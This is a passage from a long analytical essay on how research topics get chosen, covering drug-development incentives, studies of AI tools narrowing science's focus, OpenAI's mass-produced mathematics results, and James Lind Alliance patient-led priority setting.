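Economists who see the problem this way want to change what companies earn. Suppose developing a drug costs $100 million and succeeds one time in ten. A heart drug that would bring in $2 billion has an expected revenue of $200 million, which justifies the cost. A drug for a parasitic disease that would bring in $50 million has an expected revenue of only $5 million. An algorithm that doubled the chance of success would raise this to $10 million, and even certain success would bring in only half the cost. A government promise to buy $1.5 billion worth of the drug would raise the expected revenue to $150 million, making the project worthwhile without a better algorithm.

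There is some evidence that advance promises to buy medicines work. Donors promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, to be paid only as manufacturers delivered them. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines resulted and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Without such a promise, a company can fail even after its drug is approved. Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin, which acts on bacteria in the top group of WHO's list, was approved in the United States in 2018, but it sold so little that the company went bankrupt the next year. England's health service has since begun to pay a fixed yearly fee for certain new antibiotics, however few doses it uses.

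Incentives have weaknesses too. Companies were already well advanced with pneumococcal vaccines when the donors made their offer, so the money probably did more to get vaccines to children than to change what anyone researched. Somebody also has to decide which diseases qualify, so an incentive can't help with a neglected disease until somebody notices it. Since 2007, the United States has rewarded companies that win approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease with a voucher that they can sell or use to get another drug reviewed faster. Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that affects millions of people in Latin America, was not on the list until 2015.

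The best argument for better algorithms is that they can reduce costs as well as raise the chance of success. In the example, the parasite drug would be worth developing if it cost less than $5 million. Repurposing an old drug comes closer to that figure than inventing a new molecule, because the drug already exists and doctors know its risks. A nonprofit doesn't need to make a profit, so it can develop a drug that a company would ignore. Algorithms can also help identify which of 4,000 old drugs to try, which a prize can't do.

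But finding a candidate is only a small part of the work. Fajgenbaum called discovery "the fun part", with laboratory studies and trials still to come. Donald Lo of REMEDi4ALL, a European consortium that has worked with more than 300 repurposing projects, told the same meeting that most people with repurposing ideas have never developed a drug. He added that companies will often take on an old drug at a small loss if public money has paid for the evidence. This suggests that modest subsidies could do a lot for repurposing, without a billion-dollar guarantee. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) argues that systems like Robin will change drug discovery only if governments get data, regulation and incentives right.

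Sometimes a public agency can do the missing work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recently approved leucovorin, a decades-old drug, for a rare and fatal condition in which folate can't reach the brain. A controlled trial was not feasible, so FDA staff relied on a systematic review of published cases. The agency is now choosing more old drugs for similar review and is looking for those with little or no commercial interest, according to the morning session of the Reagan-Udall Foundation's meeting. Its proposed criteria require convincing evidence, an existing dosage form and a comparable safety profile. They exclude drugs that need a new formulation or were never approved.

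Money for trials and purchases will probably do more than a better ranking for diseases that have a plausible drug but no market. For diseases whose biology is still poorly understood, neither is likely to help much at first. A company can't estimate its chance of success against such a disease, so even a large prize may attract no one, and a screening model has too few links to work with. Paying for basic research on those diseases would help with both problems.

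## How AI tools change which topics scientists study

AI drug screening works best on diseases that scientists have already studied closely, because those have the most data. If scientists in other fields also pick problems that suit their AI tools, the range of topics they study could shrink, even if each scientist chooses sensibly. Bisht and colleagues cite the largest attempt to measure this, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers.

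### Finding the AI papers

The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI methods instead of applying them.

The researchers trained a language model in two rounds to find papers that use AI. They first trained it to tell papers in eight well-known AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. They then used it to find more outlets that publish mostly AI work, and trained it again on those. The model takes only titles and abstracts as input, so it misses papers that mention AI only in the main text.

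The model labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI. Human experts labelled 1,320 papers as a check, and measured against their labels, the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.875 out of 1. That is a good score, but when AI papers are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the model wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other papers, about 100,000 of its AI papers would be mistakes, and a sample of 1,320 is too small to rule this out. Such mistakes would make the two groups look more alike, so the true differences could be larger than the published ones.

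"AI" in this study mostly means methods much older than chatbots. Support vector machines and principal component analysis are among the most common. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got similar results, but they describe this part as preliminary.

### Three times the papers

Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. They also start leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

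Most of the difference in papers and citations between AI users and other scientists probably isn't due to AI. A scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a paper that uses AI, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of counting as an AI user, while one with three papers would have a 2 percent chance.

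The study's supplement has a fairer comparison. Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early citation counts but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24 percent more citations. In a similar comparison matched on early productivity, AI users published 10 percent more papers. Even this may overstate the effect, since scientists who take up AI may also be more ambitious or work in richer laboratories. But a young scientist deciding whether to learn AI methods would find a 24 percent advantage attractive, and may well believe the larger figure.

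### Measuring the range of topics

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics as follows:

1. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Papers on similar topics end up close together.
2. Software draws 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same discipline.
3. For each group, it calculates the average position, c, and each paper's distance from it.
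4. The group's "knowledge extent" is the largest of these distances. If pᵢ is the position of paper i, this is KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.
5. The software repeats this 1,000 times, and the researchers compare the medians.

The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. A single unusual paper can change this measure a lot. If five papers lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, their average is 4 and their extent, the distance from the average to the farthest paper, is 6. If the last paper were at 5 instead, the average would be 3 and the extent 2. However, AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, based on how evenly papers are spread, so outliers don't explain the whole result.

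The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, though people often take it to mean that science has narrowed by that much. The other 99.25 percent of papers still cover whatever they covered before. AI would narrow science as a whole only if scientists gave up other topics to use it, and this comparison can't show whether they did.

Some of the gap may also come from vocabulary. Papers that use neural networks tend to say so in their abstracts, which would bring their coordinates closer together even if one is about hearts and another about rocks. Papers that share any popular method might look narrow for the same reason. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology when they studied citations, and making the same comparison for knowledge extent would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

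The study's other main result is a 22 percent fall in "engagement", which is how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. If ten papers cite a study, there are 45 possible citations among them, and a fall from nine actual citations to seven would be roughly the size of the drop. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI research gathers "lonely crowds" around popular topics. But the drop may have a more harmless explanation, because a heart specialist and a geologist who both cite the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other. This fits another of the study's results, that papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those citing other papers.

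### From popular problems to large datasets

The proposed explanation for the narrowing is a feedback loop. A popular problem attracts many scientists, who build large datasets. The datasets make the problem easy to study with AI, the resulting papers get many citations, and the citations attract more scientists, who build more datasets. Each step is reasonable for the individual scientist, just as it was reasonable for Fujimura's agent to keep choosing satellite data.

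The link between data and AI use has the best evidence. Topics with more data tend to have a larger share of papers using AI, with a correlation of 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. The researchers estimated the amount of data by counting words like "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. This measure is crude because papers in a field can mention data often even when the field has little of it.

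The evidence for the first step is weaker. If scientists used AI mainly on popular problems, the topics whose non-AI papers get the most citations should also have the most AI papers, but the correlation is below 0.1. Citations per paper are only one sign of popularity, since a topic can have thousands of researchers and ordinary citation counts. Still, this suggests that AI use depends more on available data than on a topic's popularity. Funding priorities had almost no correlation with AI use either.

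Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish what causes what. A better test would check whether scientists left neighbouring topics to work on ones that had suddenly gained a large public dataset.

### Evidence that AI broadens research

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable conclusion from over a million papers. They call a paper creative if it is both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a specific problem did better at introducing new concepts.

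The two studies are compatible, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still be about the same data-rich disease as many others. The measure of creativity also includes citations, and AI papers get about twice as many as other papers, so part of their advantage may come from AI's popularity.

The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things already known. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to work on, so scientists do more incremental research. Only very capable AI makes more novel work worth attempting. If this is right, we can infer little about today's agents from results based mostly on support vector machines and image classifiers.

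Some recent evidence, however, points to narrowing at the funding stage. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) cites an analysis of American grant proposals in which those written with AI were closer in content to previously funded projects. Ding and colleagues report that such proposals were also more likely to succeed, which gives applicants a reason to keep writing them.

### Genes that scientists ignored before AI

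Scientists were crowding onto the same topics long before AI tools were common. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) reports that after two decades of intense genetic research, more than a third of these genes had almost no literature or known function.

Scientists may neglect some genes because they are hard to study, whether or not those genes matter. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) accurately predicted how many papers a human gene had from a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, along with what scientists knew about related genes in laboratory animals. The same information predicted when scientists first wrote about the gene, how much money the US National Institutes of Health spent on it, and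 whether anyone had developed drugs against it. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study. For instance, a protein that cells make in large quantities is easier to detect than a scarce one.

Scientists still neglect many genes, even though modern experiments can measure thousands at once without anyone choosing which. Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which these genes drop out of research. Experiments often link neglected genes to whatever the scientists are studying. But when the scientists summarise their results, they mostly write about genes that are already well known, and later studies continue with those.

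In this case the search covers the neglected genes, but scientists leave them out when they report the results. A scientist with 200 hits can follow up only a few, and familiar genes are easier to study because tools for them already exist and reviewers have heard of them. Richardson and colleagues made a tool that points out the understudied genes in a list of hits, so scientists can at least know when they are leaving them out.

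Even an emergency doesn't seem to change this habit much. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that early in the pandemic, scientists were ignoring human genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease, unless those genes were already well studied. The paper could not yet identify which of the ignored genes were important, and some teams may have been studying them but not yet published.

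AI tools could worsen or reduce this neglect. A model trained on published papers will learn most about the famous genes. But much of the work of following up an obscure gene is reading scattered results and planning experiments, which agents can now do cheaply.

### OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems

In mathematics, somebody else has often written the list of problems before the search begins. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 papers by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

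Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. So it fully solved about 6 percent of the whole list and special cases of about another 3 percent. One result proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. According to *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the 372 problems span 17 fields, and 31 are in number theory.

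OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain who compiled the list or how they chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 gives an overall failure rate of about 91 percent, but a full list of the failures would be more useful because it would show which fields OpenAI left out and which ones the model did poorly in.

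The published numbers suggest that the model got results more often on important problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems among 500 that AI models rated the most important in mathematics. If all 500 were on OpenAI's list, the model got results on 18 percent of them and on only 8 percent of the rest. If some of the 500 were missing from the list, the difference would be larger. This is surprising because more people have usually tried and failed to solve important problems. Important problems may also come with more published work for a model to build on, or OpenAI may not have released its less interesting results.

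The list also contained only problems that somebody had already posed. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". A search through 4,000 existing problems can't do this directly, although its proofs may suggest new questions. Roman Sauer noticed that a construction from his papers appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

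### The effect on mathematicians

Wilton's larger complaint is that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that OpenAI used up many of them in one day. These problems provide long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory results and found that they included almost all the major open problems in his field.

People pose problems because they want the answers, and a mathematician who needs one of these theorems can now use it. The problems also helped people decide what to work on next. If good mathematicians had failed to answer a question for fifty years, that was a sign that it would take new ideas. Lotz and Wenzel report that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of a "flattening of the difficulty profile". When AI can answer questions of very different difficulty from a single prompt, people lose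 their sense of which ones are deep and find it harder to pick out the few that would lead to further discoveries.

OpenAI's choices may also influence what people study next. The company plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI-produced results. These should help mathematicians understand the proofs, but they will draw attention to whichever problems the model happened to solve. OpenAI consulted an independent group of advisers at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish its results, and a similar group could advise on which problems to attempt.

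### Erdős's problems and other ready-made lists

The best-known ready-made list comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed problems throughout his career. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than a thousand of them. They are convenient for testing AI because most are short, precise and easy to paste into a prompt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has turned some of them into a benchmark with statements in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

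In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's most famous conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to an OpenAI statement reposted by Human Progress, the company found the disproof while evaluating the model, and the disproof has already led to further work in mathematics and computer science. Testing a model on a problem can therefore affect what mathematicians work on afterwards.

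Erdős chose problems he liked, mostly in number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement). His taste was excellent, but he was not trying to represent mathematics as a whole. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asks whether the Erdős problems AI had solved by then were mathematically significant, and how hard people had previously tried to solve them.

Epoch AI therefore made a second list with a more open selection process. Mathematicians propose problems, an editorial board vets them, and the published list sorts them by significance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a fixed list also lets readers see AI's successes as a share of all the problems listed. However, a computer must be able to check each solution. This rules out questions about what the right definition is, and favours problems that ask for a specific object, such as a graph with certain properties.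 The list therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory too.

### Steering away from the crowd

In *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery*, published in 2015, Andrey Rzhetsky, James Evans (a co-author of the Hao study) and two colleagues tried to calculate how scientists should divide their work among research problems. They treated biomedical chemistry as a network in which each molecule is a point and each published relationship between two molecules is a link. They measured a molecule's importance by its number of links, and a problem's difficulty by how far apart its two molecules are in the existing network.

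Researchers used millions of papers and patents to infer how scientists typically choose which link between molecules to study next. Scientists mostly chose important molecules that were close together in the network of known links, and they became more cautious over time. This strategy works well in a young field and produces steady careers, but it explores a mature field inefficiently. The researchers then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. Taking more risks and publishing failed experiments both made discovery substantially faster. Under the ranking rule, an unpublished failure leaves everybody else's p too high, so other laboratories waste time repeating it.

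In *Accelerating Science with Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and Evans built a network that includes scientists as well as materials and their properties. If many researchers who work on a property know people who work on a certain material, somebody will probably connect the two soon. Including the scientists improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 percent over models that used only the content of papers.

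Once a model can predict what scientists will find anyway, it can also look for good ideas that they won't reach. The table shows a simplified version of a score for ranking such ideas. The score is a hypothesis's plausibility minus a penalty, which is a chosen weight times the chance that scientists would reach the hypothesis without help.

| Hypothesis | Plausibility | Chance scientists reach it anyway | Score, no penalty | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 3 |
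| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −1.90 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With no penalty, A ranks first, even though somebody will probably study it soon anyway. A moderate penalty puts B first. A heavy penalty puts C first, which nobody is working on because it probably isn't true.

Sourati and Evans's actual method seems to avoid this problem, at least in the cases they tested. In an earlier paper on the same approach, they used simulations to estimate whether the suggested materials and drugs would have the desired properties. Avoiding ideas that other scientists were likely to pursue did not make the suggestions less promising, and sometimes made them more so. But a material or drug that does well in a simulation may not be useful in practice, and laboratories would have to test many of the suggestions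 to show that the method works.

Hao and colleagues think better ranking won't be enough. They want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data where data is scarce, instead of analysing the same datasets more cleverly. This addresses the cause they have the best evidence for, but it takes far more resources than changing a score.

Avoiding popular topics also doesn't show which neglected ones are worth studying, since some are neglected for good reason. A funder could learn more by spending a small share of its budget on understudied genes, picked at random from those that turn up as hits in experiments. If these genes led to useful findings about as often as popular ones did, researchers would clearly be missing many useful findings by concentrating on popular genes.

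## Patients and clinicians setting the research list

Scientists mostly choose their own topics, and they tend to follow data, citations and each other's choices. In medicine, the people who use the results sometimes write the list of questions. The James Lind Alliance (JLA), a British non-profit initiative started in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to agree on the ten most important questions for research, usually about one condition. It has supported more than 200 of these partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

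### From an open survey to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance (2021) publishes a guidebook that describes the method. A partnership takes 12 to 18 months and works like this:

1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians sets the scope, with a JLA adviser as neutral chair.
2. The group runs an open survey on what people want research to answer. Nobody has to write a proper research question, and many people send personal stories.
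3. An information specialist removes submissions outside the scope, groups similar ones and rewrites each group as a summary question.
4. The specialist checks the questions against recent systematic reviews and clinical guidelines, and drops any that research has already answered.
5. In a second survey, people typically pick the ten questions that matter most to them.
6. About 25 questions go to a workshop of 12 to 30 people. Small groups rank them, facilitators combine the rankings, and newly mixed groups revise the combined order. Everybody then agrees on the top ten.

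Researchers can't vote unless they are also patients, carers or practising clinicians, and the JLA doesn't invite drug companies. It reasons that both groups already have other ways to influence research.

After the second survey, the partnership counts patients' and clinicians' votes separately, so the larger group can't outvote the smaller. One common method turns each group's ranking into points and adds them up. With 40 questions, a group's first choice gets 40 points and its last gets 1. This favours compromise, since a question that patients rank first and clinicians rank last gets 41 points, while one that both rank 20th gets 42.

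Some partnerships therefore take each group's favourites instead. In the type 2 diabetes partnership, patients and clinicians disagreed so much that the steering group sent every question in either group's top ten to the workshop, 23 in all. It added one more from the top ten of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

### 1,299 questions about children's cancer

*Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes a British partnership that also ran separate surveys and a workshop for children.

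| Stage | People taking part | Questions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First survey | 488 | 1,299 |
| Removing 139 out-of-scope questions and merging the rest | | 108 |
| Checking the evidence | | 101 |
| Second survey | 327 | 21 |
| Adding the children's top five | 71 in surveys, 8 in a workshop | 23 |
| Final workshop | 25 | 10 |

The evidence check removed only seven questions. Research had already answered four, and ongoing studies were addressing the other three. Only two of the children's top five questions joined the shortlist, because the other three closely matched questions already on it.

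The final list begins with finding "effective and kinder" treatments. The children's first choice, improving hospital stays with things like better food, internet access and toys, came sixth.

The partnership gave equal weight to survivors, relatives and professionals in the second survey by taking each group's top ten. Only 27 survivors voted, compared with 210 relatives and friends. Each survivor could choose up to 15 of the 101 questions, so the group cast at most 405 votes, an average of about four per question. One or two votes could easily have decided which questions made the survivors' top ten.

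### Drugs on the lists and drugs in trials

The JLA grew partly out of a study of knee osteoarthritis research that Tallon and colleagues published in 2000. Most published studies tested drugs, while patients and clinicians wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping.

In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) checked whether this mismatch was more general. They compared the 126 treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 JLA partnerships with the treatments in random samples of trials recruiting in the UK and registered from 2003 to 2012. The table uses the corrected figures from their 2015 erratum.

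| Type of treatment | JLA priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Psychological and physical therapies, education, services, diet and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies unsurprisingly test drugs, but the 3 percent suggests that they rarely compare a drug with, for example, a psychological therapy, which a patient choosing between the two would want them to do. The gap between 18 and 37 percent matters more for public funders and charities because they could choose differently.

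The 18 percent probably understates patients' interest in drugs. Priorities that named no specific treatment went into the "other" category. One example was the question of which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and the answer might well be a drug. JLA lists also contain only questions that research has left open, so patients have less reason to ask about drugs if companies have already tested them thoroughly. The 14 partnerships covered conditions such as asthma, eczema and tinnitus, and only one type of cancer, while the trials could concern any disease.

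The researchers weren't neutral either, since one of them, Iain Chalmers, started the JLA, according to *Ideometrics*. None of this is likely to explain the whole gap, particularly as Tallon and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared priorities and studies for a single condition.

### What funders did with the lists

Nobody seems to know how often a JLA priority leads to a funded study. Staley, Crowe and colleagues knew of no formal audit, so for *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020) they interviewed 20 people with experience of 25 partnerships. Funders told them a top ten was only one of many influences on their decisions. Several partnership leaders said they had underestimated the work needed after the workshop to turn broad topics into fundable studies.

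The partnerships' results varied a lot. The asthma partnership led to a randomised trial of breathing exercises. The head of a British respiratory research group said the topic would never have come up otherwise. The Lyme disease partnership couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, because doctors disagree about whether the chronic form of the disease exists and how to treat it. Seven years later, no British study had addressed any of that partnership's priorities.

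The children's cancer list has had the most detailed follow-up. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance … Priorities?*, examined 452 British grants from January 2020 to July 2025, worth almost £113 million. They matched each grant to one or more of the 23 questions from the final workshop. The top priority, kinder and more effective treatments, matched 365 studies worth £94.2 million, or 83 percent of the money. Five priorities, including the children's first choice, received no funding.

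This shows how well funding matches the list, but not whether funders responded to it, since the period began almost three years before the workshop. The match is also less impressive than 83 percent suggests. The top priority is so broad that laboratory work on drug resistance counts towards it, and 85 percent of the studies matched to it were pre-clinical. All 452 grants matched at least one priority, so funders could have ignored the list completely and still appeared to follow it.

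The zero for hospital experience is also hard to interpret, because a hospital can improve its food and internet access without a research grant. Spending money on wards may be the best response to some of what the children wanted.

Research on other conditions also matches patients' lists poorly. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20 percent of studies relevant to people on or nearing dialysis addressed those patients' top ten priorities. Bish and colleagues cite a 2023 review of palliative care funding in which the top priority, care outside working hours, ranked ninth of 11 in direct funding.

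By contrast, a research network in children's emergency medicine drew up a list in 2015 without patients, and its members have since addressed most of the original priorities. They could run the studies themselves and may have listed what they already wanted to study. A list seems much more likely to change research if the people who write it control some of the money or do some of the work. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds the JLA's central team, now has a rolling call for studies based on JLA priorities. This should help, provided researchers apply.

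### Should scientists choose for themselves?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues for outside influence in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches what informed citizens would choose after deliberating together. In his ideal, representatives of every outlook in society learn from scientists what research might achieve. They then listen to one another's needs, adjust their preferences and agree on what matters most, while experts estimate each project's chance of success. In the ranking rule, citizens supply v and scientists supply p and c. Kitcher doesn't want a simple vote, because people who know little about the options may choose badly.

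He also doesn't require the deliberation to take place, as long as the agenda matches what it would have produced. This is probably his theory's weakest point, because nobody can observe the result of an imaginary meeting, so any funder can claim that its agenda matches. Something like this happened after the children's cancer workshop, when representatives of 16 funding organisations met and their views of what they were funding largely matched their views of what they should fund.

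Kitcher could reply that the ideal only has to help us identify large failures. Even without knowing exactly what informed citizens would choose, we can doubt that they would neglect diseases of the poor, relative to disease burden, as badly as researchers do. Real deliberation can then provide some evidence about the less obvious cases.

A JLA partnership is a limited version of Kitcher's ideal. Its members are people with experience of one condition, so they never compare cancer with dementia, and a government can't work out from 200 separate lists how to divide its budget. The members also rank questions by importance, which is close to ranking them by v alone. A funder may reasonably choose the fifth question on a list over the second if the fifth is much cheaper or easier to answer.

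In "The Republic of Science" (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi defends scientists' freedom to choose their own problems. He compares them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, they get almost nowhere. If one person directs everybody, the group can do little more than that person can plan. They do best working in sight of one another, because each piece somebody fits shows the others what to try next. Polanyi argues that scientists similarly pick problems that suit their skills and adjust as results appear, and that no planner could know as much as they do collectively.

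But scientists can coordinate well and still neglect the problems other people need solved. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of British trials from 1980 to 2002. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly funded ideas that researchers proposed, and the resulting trials mainly tested drugs, most often for cancer and heart disease. Health departments chose topics first and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and health problems. Scientists may not coordinate that well either. Rzhetsky, Evans and their colleagues found that biomedical researchers' usual choices of what to study explored a mature field inefficiently.

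Polanyi would reply that his argument concerns pure science, whose benefits nobody can predict. He recalls being asked on the radio in January 1945, along with Bertrand Russell, what practical use relativity might have. Neither could think of one. The atomic bomb, which he counted as an application, followed a few months later. A committee choosing research for its usefulness would have had little reason to support Einstein.

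This reply defends basic research much better than it defends scientists' choice of clinical trials. Patients know better than most scientists whether they would use breathing exercises, so they should have a large say in whether researchers test those exercises. They can also say how much they would value a cancer drug with milder side effects, but most can't say which protein to study to develop one.

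### Who writes the final wording

The JLA calls the rewriting of submissions "interpretative and subjective". Its guidebook gives an example from a partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause. Three sample comments praised internet support groups, a family doctor who visited or phoned, nurses available by phone, and having numbers to call. They were summarised as a question about whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of the comments mentioned weekly calls, chemotherapy or hospital admissions. The rewriting made the question easier to test, but a trial that measured admissions could miss that one patient valued knowing somebody would call back.

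Merging submissions removes detail as well. De Silva, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report in *What Matters Most* that subcommittees in an Australian partnership held 18 meetings to turn 602 submissions into 49 questions. Merging also weakens the evidence check, because research may have answered several of the submissions behind a broad question without answering the whole question. The Australian check removed none of the 49 questions, and *Mapping the future* reports that none of the 36 questions in a rheumatoid arthritis partnership was sufficiently answered.

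*Research priorities for mental health and circadian science* describes a partnership that excluded 418 of 964 submissions before the vote because they were out of scope or too vague. People who find it hard to write precisely may have had more of their submissions excluded than others did.

The JLA requires each partnership to publish its original submissions beside the summary questions, so outsiders can check the rewriting. A second team could write its own questions from a random sample of submissions without seeing the partnership's versions. If the two sets differed a lot, the wording would depend heavily on who did the rewriting.

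Facilitators have a less obvious influence in the workshop. They sort the question cards into rough groups after the first discussion. Later discussion groups start from the combined ranking and concentrate on its upper half, so a question that does badly in the first round may get little discussion in the second. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, conclude from interviews that uncertainties about the process may affect which questions reach the top ten.

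### Who is missing

The JLA acknowledges that different people on a different day could produce a different top ten. Some evidence suggests the results are fairly stable. In *Australian research priorities for inherited retinal diseases*, all four small groups had at least eight of their own top ten in the combined top ten. But they had only 16 questions to rank, so two randomly chosen top tens would share about six. The combined list also came from the groups' own rankings. A better test would be a second workshop with new people and the same questions.

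Stable results could still leave out the same people every time. In the British children's cancer survey, men, ethnic minorities and primary care staff were under-represented. The Australian partnership heard from 29 people aged 18 or under in its first survey and 12 in its second, but none attended the workshop. It also rejected 18 of 83 applications to attend as fraudulent, partly because they came from outside Australia. In *Pediatric Hospital Care Research Priorities Within a Regional Whole‐of‐Life Health Service*, a similar exercise, all 24 workshop participants were women. A "global" partnership on a form of Crohn's disease got 80 percent of its first-survey responses from high-income countries, according to *What are the top 10 global research priorities for perianal Crohn’s disease?*

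Extra effort can widen participation. A Dutch partnership on childhood arthritis put paper surveys in clinics, which brought in more people with less education, and held groups for children aged 10 to 13. One topic returned to the top ten during the final discussion partly because the children had ranked it first.

Questions that nobody involved knows to ask are harder to include. Patients can't ask about a treatment they have never heard of, and someone with an undiagnosed disease has no reason to answer a survey about it. Partnerships can add research recommendations from reviews and guidelines, but some leave out the more technical ones because lay voters would struggle with them. A condition gets a list only if somebody starts a partnership and finds money for it, much as software gets into OSS-Fuzz only if somebody applies.

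### AI in priority setting

Organisers have begun to try AI in these exercises. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, see it as a fast and cheap complement to conventional methods but warn that its decisions are opaque. In *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools* (2026), they asked five AI tools for priorities on treating cancer, COVID-19, HIV and Alzheimer's disease. Gemini's answers were very similar to the other tools', and the largest difference was between DeepSeek's and Perplexity's.

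Comparing AI tools' priorities with people's is more useful than comparing the tools with each other, because agreement between tools doesn't show that patients would agree with them. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports "striking similarities and interesting differences" between ChatGPT's priorities for pandemic preparedness and those from a human exercise. *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* also compares language models' suggestions with an international consensus.

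A model that learned about a disease mainly from published research may well reproduce researchers' preference for drugs. Using AI to sort submissions would be safer, and sorting takes up much of the information specialist's 20 to 30 days of work. The steering group could then spend more time checking whether the summary questions still reflect what people wrote.

There is little evidence on letting affected people set the targets or scores of an AI search system, and in the existing examples they have only partial control. Maintainers can guide OSS Scanner within their own projects, but Anthropic decides which projects to accept. Every Cure's community panel sets priorities only among drug–disease pairs that already look promising.

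Patients could have a say earlier. For example, a JLA-style partnership could name 100 diseases, and Every Cure's reviewers would read the ten best pairs for each, whatever their scores. That would be 1,000 pairs, compared with the almost 15,000 they looked at in a year and a half.
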